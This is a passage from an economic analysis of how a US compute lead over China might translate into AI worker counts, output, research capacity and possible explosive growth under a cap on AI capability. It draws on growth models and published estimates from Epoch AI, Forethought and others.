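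Epoch AI's 2025 estimate works out to about 15 worker-equivalents per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could have supported about 290 million worker-equivalents. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 140 to 720 million, a range that includes that figure, but it is for the much larger stock of chips expected by the end of 2027. The newer estimate therefore implies considerably more hardware per worker, which makes sense if the newer models are larger and their tasks longer.

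Speed can cause the same double counting as hours. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected one leading company to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of its compute. Those million copies would equal 50 million workers after adjusting for speed. Dean was forecasting superintelligent systems, so the figures don't apply to capped AI, but anyone estimating the number of AI workers has to make clear whether the number already includes speed.

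### Adding the human workers

Suppose the world runs 100 million agents at once, near the middle of Epoch AI's range. If they are distributed in the same proportions as AI compute, with 72 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in China, the United States has 72 million and China has 10 million. Multiplying by 4.2 gives about 302 million worker-equivalents for the United States and 42 million for China.

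According to official counts, about 160 million people were employed in the United States in 2024 and 730 million in China. Adding these to the AI workers gives a total of 462 million workers for the United States and 772 million for China. The United States has 7.2 times as many AI workers as China but only 0.6 times as much total labour.

In general, if H stands for a country's human workers and N for its running agents, the ratio of total labour is

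R = (H_L + hN_L) / (H_F + hN_F)

R is close to the ratio of the two populations of workers when there are few agents, and it approaches the ratio of the agents as their number grows. The split in the table stays at 72 to 10, and only the number of agents in the world changes.

| Agents running worldwide | US total (millions) | China total (millions) | US total relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|
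| None | 160 | 730 | 0.22 |
| 33 million | 260 | 744 | 0.35 |
| 100 million | 462 | 772 | 0.60 |
| 171 million | 677 | 802 | 0.84 |
| 219 million | 822 | 822 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 billion | 5,906 | 1,528 | 3.9 |

To find the point where the leader draws level, divide the gap in human workers by the labour that each additional agent adds to the leader's margin:

N* = (H_F − H_L) / (h × (a_L − a_F))

Here a is each country's share of the world's agents. With a gap of 570 million people, N* is 570 / (4.2 × 0.62), or about 219 million agents. That is above the top of Epoch AI's range for leading models, but far fewer than the same chips could run with a model that needs little compute. Even after the crossing, the combined lead grows slowly, reaching five to one only at 3.8 billion agents.

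China's exact share of the chips has little effect on this result. If it had 5 per cent instead of 10, the United States would draw level once the world had enough chips for about 203 million agents. The share of the hardware that runs workers matters more. If only a fifth of it does, the world would need enough chips for 1.1 billion agents before the United States drew level.

The example also treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, which could overstate or understate the agent's output. An agent writing 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 an hour. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, so an hour of the agent's time would be worth between about an eighth of a human hour and one and a quarter human hours. Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people, though the quality varies. If an agent-hour were worth only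 half a human hour, the crossing would move to about 440 million agents.

### Counting office work alone

Adding AI workers to a country's whole workforce is misleading in one way, because most of these agents work at a computer and can't replace a farmer, a welder or a nurse. Many of China's 730 million workers do jobs that AI workers could not, so it makes more sense to compare AI and human workers only in the kind of work they share.

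Li and Bye use an estimate of 100 million American knowledge workers. Adding 302 million AI worker-equivalents brings the American total to 402 million. China has 42 million AI worker-equivalents, so it would need 360 million human knowledge workers to match the United States, or about half of everyone employed in China. A figure for China's knowledge workers would depend heavily on who counts as one, so the table shows three possibilities.

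| Chinese office workers (assumed) | US office labour relative to China's, at 100 million agents | Agents worldwide at which the US draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.1 | 19 million |
| 200 million | 1.7 | 38 million |
| 300 million | 1.2 | 77 million |

With any of these numbers, 100 million agents would put the United States ahead in office work, though by far less than seven to one. The United States would also need far fewer agents to match China in office work than in labour as a whole. With 33 million agents, the lower end of Epoch AI's range, it would lead if China had 150 million office workers and trail slightly if China had 200 million.

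How much the additional office labour is worth is a separate matter, because the hundred-millionth analyst adds less than the first.

### When AI workers become cheaper to run

If both countries benefit equally from lower running costs, the ratio between their AI workforces stays at 7.2. But the ratio of their total labour changes, because each country's AI workforce grows while its human workforce stays the same size. In the table, the 100 million agents above become ten times cheaper to run.

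| Who has the improvement | US AI workers relative to China's | US total labour relative to China's |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.2 | 0.60 |
| Both | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Only the United States | 72 | 4.1 |
| Only China | 0.72 | 0.40 |

If both sides can run each AI worker on less compute, the United States goes from well behind to well ahead in total labour with the same compute lead, because China's large population then matters less relative to chips. If only China has the improvement, it overtakes the United States in AI workers and extends its lead in total labour.

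The same thing can happen if the two countries choose different models. Suppose American firms run Claude Fable 5 on their share of the chips expected through 2027, while Chinese firms run DeepSeek V4 Pro on theirs. The United States would have 22 to 43 million agents and China 190 million. These agents would not be equally good workers today, but under a cap, once a cheap model reaches the permitted level, a more expensive one would be no more capable. American firms can also run DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it is an open model, so China's larger number of agents would be an advantage only as long as American firms chose not to switch.

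How soon a tenfold improvement might come depends on how one measures costs. Epoch AI reports that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year, and at that rate it would take about eleven months. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. It fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half, so a tenfold fall would take a little over three years. The index is sensitive to how one measures quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changes the yearly rate by 0.49 log points.

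Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, increased the number of tokens used faster than the price of each token fell. The price of a task is the right measure for counting workers, since a worker that needs ten times as many tokens takes up ten times as much of a chip. But some of the extra tokens improve the answers. Developers under a binding cap could not sell ability above the limit, so they would have less reason to make models think for longer and more reason to make them reach the same answer in fewer tokens. The price of a task would then probably start to fall again, and the number of AI workers would grow even without new chips.

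## Estimating what the extra workers add to output and research

A country with seven times as many office workers won't produce seven times as much, because office workers need other things to work with. Seven times as many architects can design seven times as many houses, but the number built also depends on land, bricks, cranes and bricklayers. Economists call such inputs complements, meaning that the less a country has of one, the less it gains from more of another. Research has complements too, such as laboratories and computing time. Researchers can also duplicate each other's work, and seven teams that make the same discovery add no more to knowledge than one.

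### Output when the machines stay the same

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can use more of one input to make up for having less of another. At zero they can't do it at all, as when a second driver joins a lorry that already has one. At infinity the two inputs are interchangeable. A standard formula covers the whole range:

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

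Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is labour, and a and 1 − a are the weights on capital and labour. When σ equals one, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas form, Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

In this example, labour has a weight of 0.7, and capital, labour and output all start at 1. If labour grows sevenfold and capital stays fixed, output rises to 7^0.7, or about 3.9, under Cobb–Douglas. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5 instead, output rises to 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/7), or 2.5. Adding more workers then shrinks only the 0.7/7 term, so output can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

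| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 7 times the labour | Output with 70 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 17 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.9 | 20 | None |

The choice of σ changes the answer by little more than half if the increase is sevenfold. If running costs fell tenfold, the increase would be seventyfold, and the choice of σ would change the answer by a factor of six.

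Most of the evidence on σ comes from factories. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and a second-hand range of economic estimates that works out to between 0.45 and 0.87. Studies that cover longer periods tend to find higher values, and Cobb–Douglas, in which σ is one, describes long-run growth well. Forethought's explanation, borrowed from the economist Charles Jones, is that when firms suddenly get more workers, they can't do much with them on the existing machines, but over the years they devise methods that suit the new mix. A value between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore seems reasonable for the first few years, and a value near one for the decades after. Neither value is certain, because the ratio of labour to capital in these studies often varies only about twofold.

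However, no country is about to get seven times its present labour. In the earlier example with 100 million agents, the American workforce, counting both humans and AI, grows 2.9-fold, from 160 million to 462 million, and the Chinese workforce grows by 6 per cent. With machines unchanged and σ between 0.5 and 1, American output would rise by 84 to 110 per cent and Chinese output by 4 per cent. American output relative to China's would therefore rise by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.0, even though the United States has 7.2 times as many AI workers.

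Even that is generous, since it assumes AI workers can do any job. Suppose instead that they do only office work, and give office work an illustrative weight of 0.5, with machines and manual work sharing the other half. American office labour grows from 100 million to 402 million, which doubles output under Cobb–Douglas and raises it by 60 per cent if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, adding office workers could never more than double output. If China has 200 million office workers and the same weights, its output rises by about 10 per cent, and the American gain relative to China falls to a factor of between 1.5 and 1.8.

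These are one-off increases, calculated with the stock of machines held fixed. A richer country would build more machines and buy more chips. Whether that could lead to superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, is a separate question.

### How many researchers can work at once

A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by running the same process twice. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the progress, because a second copy of a blueprint is worth nothing to someone who has the first.

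Growth models usually make the speed of progress proportional to R^λ, where R is the amount of research effort and λ lies between zero and one. If λ is 0.5, seven times as many researchers speed up progress 2.6-fold and seventy times as many speed it up 8.4-fold. Each extra researcher adds less than the last, but there is no limit to how much progress can speed up. Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible because no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in the next ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and each round can start only after the previous one ends.

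Trammell therefore adds a limit set by what he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide a job, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a good simulator of the factory, which lets engineers test many changes at once, and software for running teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb.

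A limit on how many researchers a field can absorb can shrink or erase the advantage from a compute lead. Suppose the leader has seven million AI researchers and the follower has one million, all in one field. If the field can absorb ten million, the leader's advantage is sevenfold. If it can absorb two million, the advantage is twofold, and if it can absorb only half a million, there is no advantage. The leader could move its surplus researchers into other fields, but it would then be ahead in how many problems it studies rather than in how fast it solves each one.

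The limit can rise, since parallelization technology is itself something people and AIs can improve. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast they do so:

- If it improves at least as quickly as research effort grows, the usual models hold, including any explosion of progress they predict.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still comes, but more slowly.
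- If it improves only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate for ever.

Nobody knows which of these is right. To find out, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and a fixed amount of time. The problem could be how to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible, which enthusiasts already compete to do. The test would show at what size additional agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Fixing the time matters because progress also slows for a separate reason, which is that the easy improvements run out. For a human benchmark on the same task, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that a further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly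 $2,500 in human labour.

#### What tests with many agents have found

*Agensh* (2026), which describes a system for organising large groups of agents, ran an experiment close to this design, but on software instead of research. It gave groups of different sizes six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. One agent passed 34 per cent of the tests and 128 agents passed 51 per cent. Increasing the group eightfold, to 1,024 agents, raised the pass rate by only four percentage points, to 55 per cent.

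The larger groups were also faster. Eight agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the 90-minute check, and 128 agents had done so by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents worked about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. At that value, a sevenfold lead in workers would make the work 2.2 times as fast. This estimate is crude because it comes from one task with widely spaced checks. It may also overstate the speed-up in research, because the finished program already shows how to divide this task into parts.

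Results nearer to AI research are less encouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents in parallel on four problems. They beat a single agent on three, by 21 per cent in one case, but showed no gain on improving a small language model's training, the task most like NanoGPT. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that going from 10 agents to 20 usually raised total output but lowered efficiency per agent. The efficiency of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 95 per cent to 30 per cent.

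But coordination methods do improve. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had agents speed up small programs that run on AI chips. Programs from agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles ran in 2 to 28 per cent less time than programs from agents that explored independently. Sharing without specialised roles did worse in all seven comparisons.

The largest example comes from mathematics. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), about ten thousand agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group received and carried insights between groups. They never tried the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much using ten thousand helped. The proof does show that a lab can succeed with that many agents on one problem if people help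 direct them.

#### Which advantages of AI researchers survive a cap

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, even if AI is capped at human level, because their advantages have little to do with intelligence. A lab can start a new copy with the same knowledge and notes as an existing one, while a person needs years of education and then months to settle in. Copies can read each other's code and experiment logs directly, and they don't leave to found a competitor. Trammell expects the ease of copying and sharing to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

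A larger AI workforce could in principle also benefit from diversity of thought, but at present this is a weakness. Copies of one model share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. Developers may eventually be able to train copies that differ more than people do. Until then, the last six million copies of a model may mostly have the same ideas as the first million.

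A cap removes the advantage of rising intelligence. Without one, AIs doing research could keep getting better at judging which ideas are worth trying, a skill that researchers call taste. Forethought cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. That is a tiny sample of guesses, but it suggests that where the cap falls within the human range could matter more than a sevenfold lead in numbers. A country whose AIs match the best human researchers could outpace one that has many more AIs but caps them at the level of the median employee.

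### Whether experiments hold researchers back

AI research needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and the other 10 per cent on final training runs. If experiments and thinking are complements, adding researchers without adding chips for experiments will eventually achieve very little.

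Forethought calculates how much extra researchers alone could speed up research, using the production formula with compute in place of machines and equal weights on compute and thinking. If σ is about 0.83, research can never go more than about 30 times as fast as today, even with unlimited researchers. The limit falls to about 6 times today's speed if σ is 0.71, which is close to the estimate for manufacturing, and to 2 times if σ is 0.5. Research would approach these limits slowly. With σ at 0.83, a thousand times as much thinking would speed it up only about tenfold.

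Forethought doubts that the limits are really so low, and gives several reasons. Some of them depend on whether there is a cap:

- The estimates of σ come from adding workers, not from making workers cleverer or faster. A cap rules out cleverer workers beyond the human range, so only the point about speed remains.
- What research needs is experiments, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Sceptics answer that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. A cap helps here, because models that stop at human level need not keep growing.
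- Researchers can look for methods that need fewer experiments, or smaller ones, and can stop unpromising experiments early. Nothing about this requires more than human ability.
- A limit below 10 seems too low to anyone who lists what an unlimited supply of good researchers could do. This is an appeal to judgement, and a sceptic can simply disagree.

Forethought concludes that the true limit is probably above 30, and that experiments would hold research back only at a late stage.

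Direct evidence from AI companies is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far each company shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A large shift would suggest that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. Counting compute directly, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean no ceiling. When they counted how many experiments of nearly the largest size a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, at which more researchers would add nothing without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second version but didn't put great weight on it, since they had to guess much of the data. Ho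 and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that existing data can't settle such questions.

This dispute matters less for comparing two countries, because a country with seven times the chips of its rival can have seven times as many AI researchers and also run seven times as many experiments. The formula then gives it seven times the research effort whatever σ is, before any loss from duplicated work. A shortage of experiments slows both countries but doesn't change the ratio between them. The value of σ would matter if the leader had seven times as many AI researchers but only the same compute for experiments. If σ were 0.83 and each country had at least a thousand times as much research labour as it has now, the leader's research would then go just 1.4 times as fast as the follower's.

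A compute lead should give a larger advantage in AI research, and in other work done on computers, than in fields such as medicine or materials, where research relies on other equipment. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, explains the gains from AI in any field by three things: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In cancer research the bottlenecks include patients and laboratories, which a lead in chips does not supply.

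How much a country gains from being ahead in AI research also depends on the cap. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They calculate that this loop could keep accelerating on its own if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate the current figure at 9 per cent, using a survey answer that they think is too high, but they expect the figure to rise. A binding cap would break this loop, but better algorithms could still make AI researchers cheaper to run, so a country could run more of them and find still better algorithms.

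### Most tasks or all tasks

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether that second loop can take off. The usual models use a single count of researchers, so enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the count with a list of tasks.

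AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in the work of one researcher. When AI labour is plentiful, people do only the tasks that AI can't, and research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. It is below one, so the first term shrinks towards zero as X grows. That leaves a ceiling of

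L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is L / 0.1², or 100 times the capacity of the human researchers alone. One factor of ten comes from people concentrating on the remaining tenth of the tasks, which gives each of those tasks ten times as many people. The other comes from abundant work on the automated tasks, which partly makes up for scarce work on the rest. If AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling rises to 10,000 times. If AI can do everything, there is no ceiling, and capacity is L + X.

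Growth models usually put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, so 0.5 is at the cautious end. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling at 90 per cent would be about 370 times. These ceilings assume an unlimited supply of AI labour. With ten AI researchers for each person, capacity could not exceed 11 times, whatever the ceiling.

The formula can also compare two countries. In the table, both have the same number of human researchers, the leader has seven times as much AI labour as the follower, and σ is 0.5. Each entry is the leader's research capacity as a multiple of the follower's.

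| Follower's AI researchers per human researcher | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.07 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the compute lead becomes less useful as AI labour grows, because both countries end up with more than enough of it and too few people for the last tenth. The ratio of their research capacities is then the ratio of their human researchers, so a country with fewer chips but more scientists would be ahead. If AI can do every task, human researchers add little, and the sevenfold compute lead gives a sevenfold lead in research capacity.

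"Human-level AI" can mean either of these, and which one it means may depend on how the cap works. Conjecture's proposal to keep a person in the loop would deliberately keep α below one. Even a cap that permits human-level skill at everything might leave α below one for a long time, because AI abilities are uneven.

The gap could close quickly if developers are free to close it. Tadepalli estimates the speed from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and by this estimate each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that until then only people could do. Two doublings would take the automated share from 90 per cent to over 98 per cent. But this extrapolates from the lengths of just 96 tasks, mostly in software, and part of the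 growth in time horizons comes from larger training runs, not better algorithms.

Tadepalli asks whether research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. For that to happen, each doubling of cumulative research must at least double both the amount of AI labour that the chips supply and the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for AI labour and 3.45 for the ceiling, so both conditions are met, the first only narrowly. Allowing for uncertainty, both held in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The AI labour condition was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations.

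A cap at human level on every task would not by itself prevent this kind of explosion, since the model doesn't need AI to do anything that people can't. But the model counts better work on an automated task as greater efficiency, and a cap would remove some of that gain. Because the first condition is so close to its threshold, even a small loss could stop the acceleration. In the model, a cap that permanently reserved some tasks for people would certainly stop it, because the ceiling would no longer rise. The model also leaves out compute for experiments.

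Other economists agree that the last tasks to be automated are decisive, but disagree about how long those tasks will hold back growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that economic growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", which delays the large gains. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

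Tadepalli's model always leaves some tasks for people, so it is not suited to the case in which none are left. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, analyses that case for the whole economy, with computers also controlling the machines that do physical work. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, human labour and compute add together, and output grows in proportion to compute. Technology then improves at the growth rate of compute divided by β, a number that measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute doubles every year and β is 2, technology doubles every two years, which is about 41 per cent growth a year. Restrepo finds that growth becomes explosive only if the growth of compute does.

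A compute lead matters more in this world than in any of the earlier examples. In the long run, the level of technology is proportional to compute to the power 1/β. If two countries do research separately and β is 2, a 7.2-fold compute lead gives the leader 2.7 times better technology. Since the leader also has 7.2 times the compute at work, it produces about 19 times the output. This ratio does not grow if both countries' compute grows at the same rate.

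That factor of 19 is close to an upper limit for a lead of this size with β at 2. Restrepo's formula assumes that doubling research effort always doubles progress, which Trammell disputes. With a λ of 0.4, the lead in technology would shrink from 2.7-fold to about 1.5-fold, and the lead in output to about 11-fold. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader's discoveries, and that a country with more chips has correspondingly more energy and more machines for the chips to control.

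## Judging whether one country or firm could outgrow the rest of the world

In Restrepo's model, the leader's advantage in output stays constant as long as both countries' compute grows at the same rate. Tom Davidson argues in an August 2025 essay for Forethought that a lead could instead keep widening, because larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones once AI has automated both desk work and physical work. He says the leader could end up producing more than 99 per cent of the world's output.

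### How a lead could widen by itself

Today a rich country can build more factories, but it can't manufacture the workers to staff them. Once AI and robots can do the work, the country can add labour by buying chips and robots, then spend the extra output on more of them. Some of the new workers also do research that makes the rest more productive, so the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.

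Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y is output after t years, Y₀ is output at the start, and k sets how strongly growth responds to size. The growth rate at any moment is k times Y, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. In the table, the leader starts at 2, the follower starts at 1, and k is 0.02. The last column shows the result if both grow exponentially at the same rate.

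| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio with equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 2 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 26 | 2 |

In year 25 the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can describe only the years before growth runs into some limit.

The follower reaches the leader's starting output in year 25 and stays 25 years behind for as long as the equation holds. The ratio of their outputs rises because the economies grow by a larger factor in each successive 25 years. In a similar example from Davidson, an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3 per cent a year. If both later reach a stage at which output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as its rival.

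Growth may respond to size much less strongly than this. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use standard growth theory to derive a growth rate that rises roughly with output to the power 0.3. An economy twice as large then grows only 1.23 times as fast. If the follower again starts out growing at 2 per cent a year, the leader takes 91 years, instead of 20, to go from twice the follower's size to six times. But if automation had already raised the follower's growth to 50 per cent a year, this would take less than four years.

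### Why the loop needs more workers and not better ones

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth speeds up if an economy has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling everything it can invest in more than doubles its output. Their measure of returns to scale is the sum of two numbers:

c = b + r

Here b is the return to physical inputs, including AI workers. It equals 1 if doubling the number of machines and workers doubles output. r is the percentage by which a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity. It is added to b because many factories can use the same idea at once. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy, so growth accelerates as long as b is above 0.68.

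Neither number depends on workers being cleverer than people, so a cap on quality doesn't stop the loop. The estimate of r comes from human researchers, so it arguably suits capped AI better than superintelligence. A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, of the kind Trammell describes, could stop the acceleration. If that limit pushed r close to zero, and b were 1, the economy could still grow quickly but at a steady rate, and the ratio between two such economies would stay the same.

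Davidson and colleagues divide the feedback loop into a technological part, in which progress in one field of research helps others, and an economic part, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of research in other fields leads to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. But they calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, some of which a cap would interrupt, so the six-year figure can't be applied to the capped case.

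### Why physical work has to be automated too

AI workers that can only do office work soon run short of machines and manual workers to work with, so the loop needs robots as well as chips.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that human-level AI would bring capable robots with it. People have operated machines by remote control since the late 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to build underwater structures, so robots have lacked cheap, competent control rather than hardware. An AI that can do every remote job should be able to provide that control. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it ran around the clock. The argument depends on AI reaching human level at physical control, and today's robots are at the stage of folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

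Binder used US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. If production methods stayed as they were in 2017, output could double about once a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which sets out the calculation in detail, puts the doubling time between nine months and 1.2 years after allowing for costlier mining and construction delays, and between 1.2 and 2.2 years if people also consume part of the output. Today's economy would take several years to convert before it could grow this fast.

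Growth in Binder's model is very fast but only exponential, so the ratio between two countries' production changes only if one starts earlier or reinvests more. A two-year head start gives the leader four times the production, and the ratio then stays at four. If one country reinvests more, the ratio keeps growing. For example, if two countries start at equal size, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production after two years and about five times after four.

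Chips are also a small part of such an economy. At the fastest possible growth, data centres would make up about 0.5 per cent of output and robot manufacturing 1.4 per cent, while construction and machinery together would make up more than a third. Making robots and compute ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time only from about 11 months to 18. A compute lead would therefore matter mostly for starting the process. A rival with a seventh of the chips but more machine-tool makers and building firms might start later and still end up with the larger economy. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a version of this in which authoritarian states lose the race to develop human-level AI but build the automated industry first.

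A cap that reserves some tasks for people would eventually stop the loop. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years. Binder expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then, but the cap would not let it. The size of the human workforce would then limit output, which would favour China.

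### Trade and the threshold of half

The hyperbolic example treats each country as if it grew on its own. Countries that trade share inputs and ideas, so Davidson argues that the size of the trading bloc determines the growth rate. The United States produces about 25 per cent of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries continued, the rest of the world would be a bloc three times its size and would outgrow it. A country can therefore outgrow the rest of the world only if it, or a bloc it leads, starts with more than half of world output.

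Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that threshold, and compares this with the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 72 per cent of world output. The same rise would give China two thirds.

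The comparison shows that a technological leader can raise its share of world output many times over, but it is weak evidence that any country could pass one half. Britain took four centuries to grow its share eightfold, from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. A country that starts at 25 per cent has far less room to grow, since it could at most quadruple its share.

The increase is smaller in the earlier example, where 100 million AI workers roughly doubled American output on existing machines. If the rest of the world gained as little as China did in that example, the American share of world output would rise from 25 per cent to between 37 and 40 per cent. A 7.2-fold compute lead would not by itself take the United States past half. Further growth would have to come from investment in machines and robots, where the compute lead helps less.

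A bloc might reach the threshold more easily than a single country. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent of world output, which is over the threshold, but the bloc would fall below it if Canada left.

A slim majority would also take a very long time to matter. Under the hyperbolic equation, a bloc that starts with 51 per cent has to grow almost 25-fold to become twice the size of the rest of the world. Starting from 72 per cent, it has to grow 59-fold to reach 99 per cent. If it doubled in size every year, that would take about six years, so it could happen in a fully automated economy. For comparison, Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output.

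### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to reproduce the work of companies such as ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Davidson grants that the economic loss would be large but thinks a leader might accept it. If a break in trade cut output to a third everywhere, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten to separate in order to get terms of trade that let it keep growing faster than the others.

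This reply relies on both sides losing about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and loses two thirds of that in the break, while the rest of the world, which still has ASML and the Taiwanese chip factories, loses only one third. The leader's share then falls from 60 per cent to 43, making it the smaller bloc.

Davidson adds that dominance would be worth a few weeks of slower growth. That may be true if output doubles every few weeks. If it doubles once a year, as Binder estimates, a country whose output fell to one third would need about 19 months to recover, and it would have to find substitutes for its missing suppliers in the meantime. A leader with capped AI could assign a great many engineers to reproducing ASML's machines, but none of them would be better than ASML's own engineers, and they would still have to build and test each version.

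### Copying and spying

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. A leader has to discover each new technology, while a follower can buy the product and take it apart, or learn from what the leader publishes. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades this way. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even the published graph of how its performance rose with inference compute helped others build similar systems.

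The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. AI workers are most useful when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside the United States. American firms would therefore compete to sell AI labour abroad. Davidson gives the example of American AI instructing workers in German factories on how to build new robots, which would then be in Germany. Each sale makes the American seller richer, but the buyer's country also learns from it, and the seller has no reason to hold back on that account. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer for a time.

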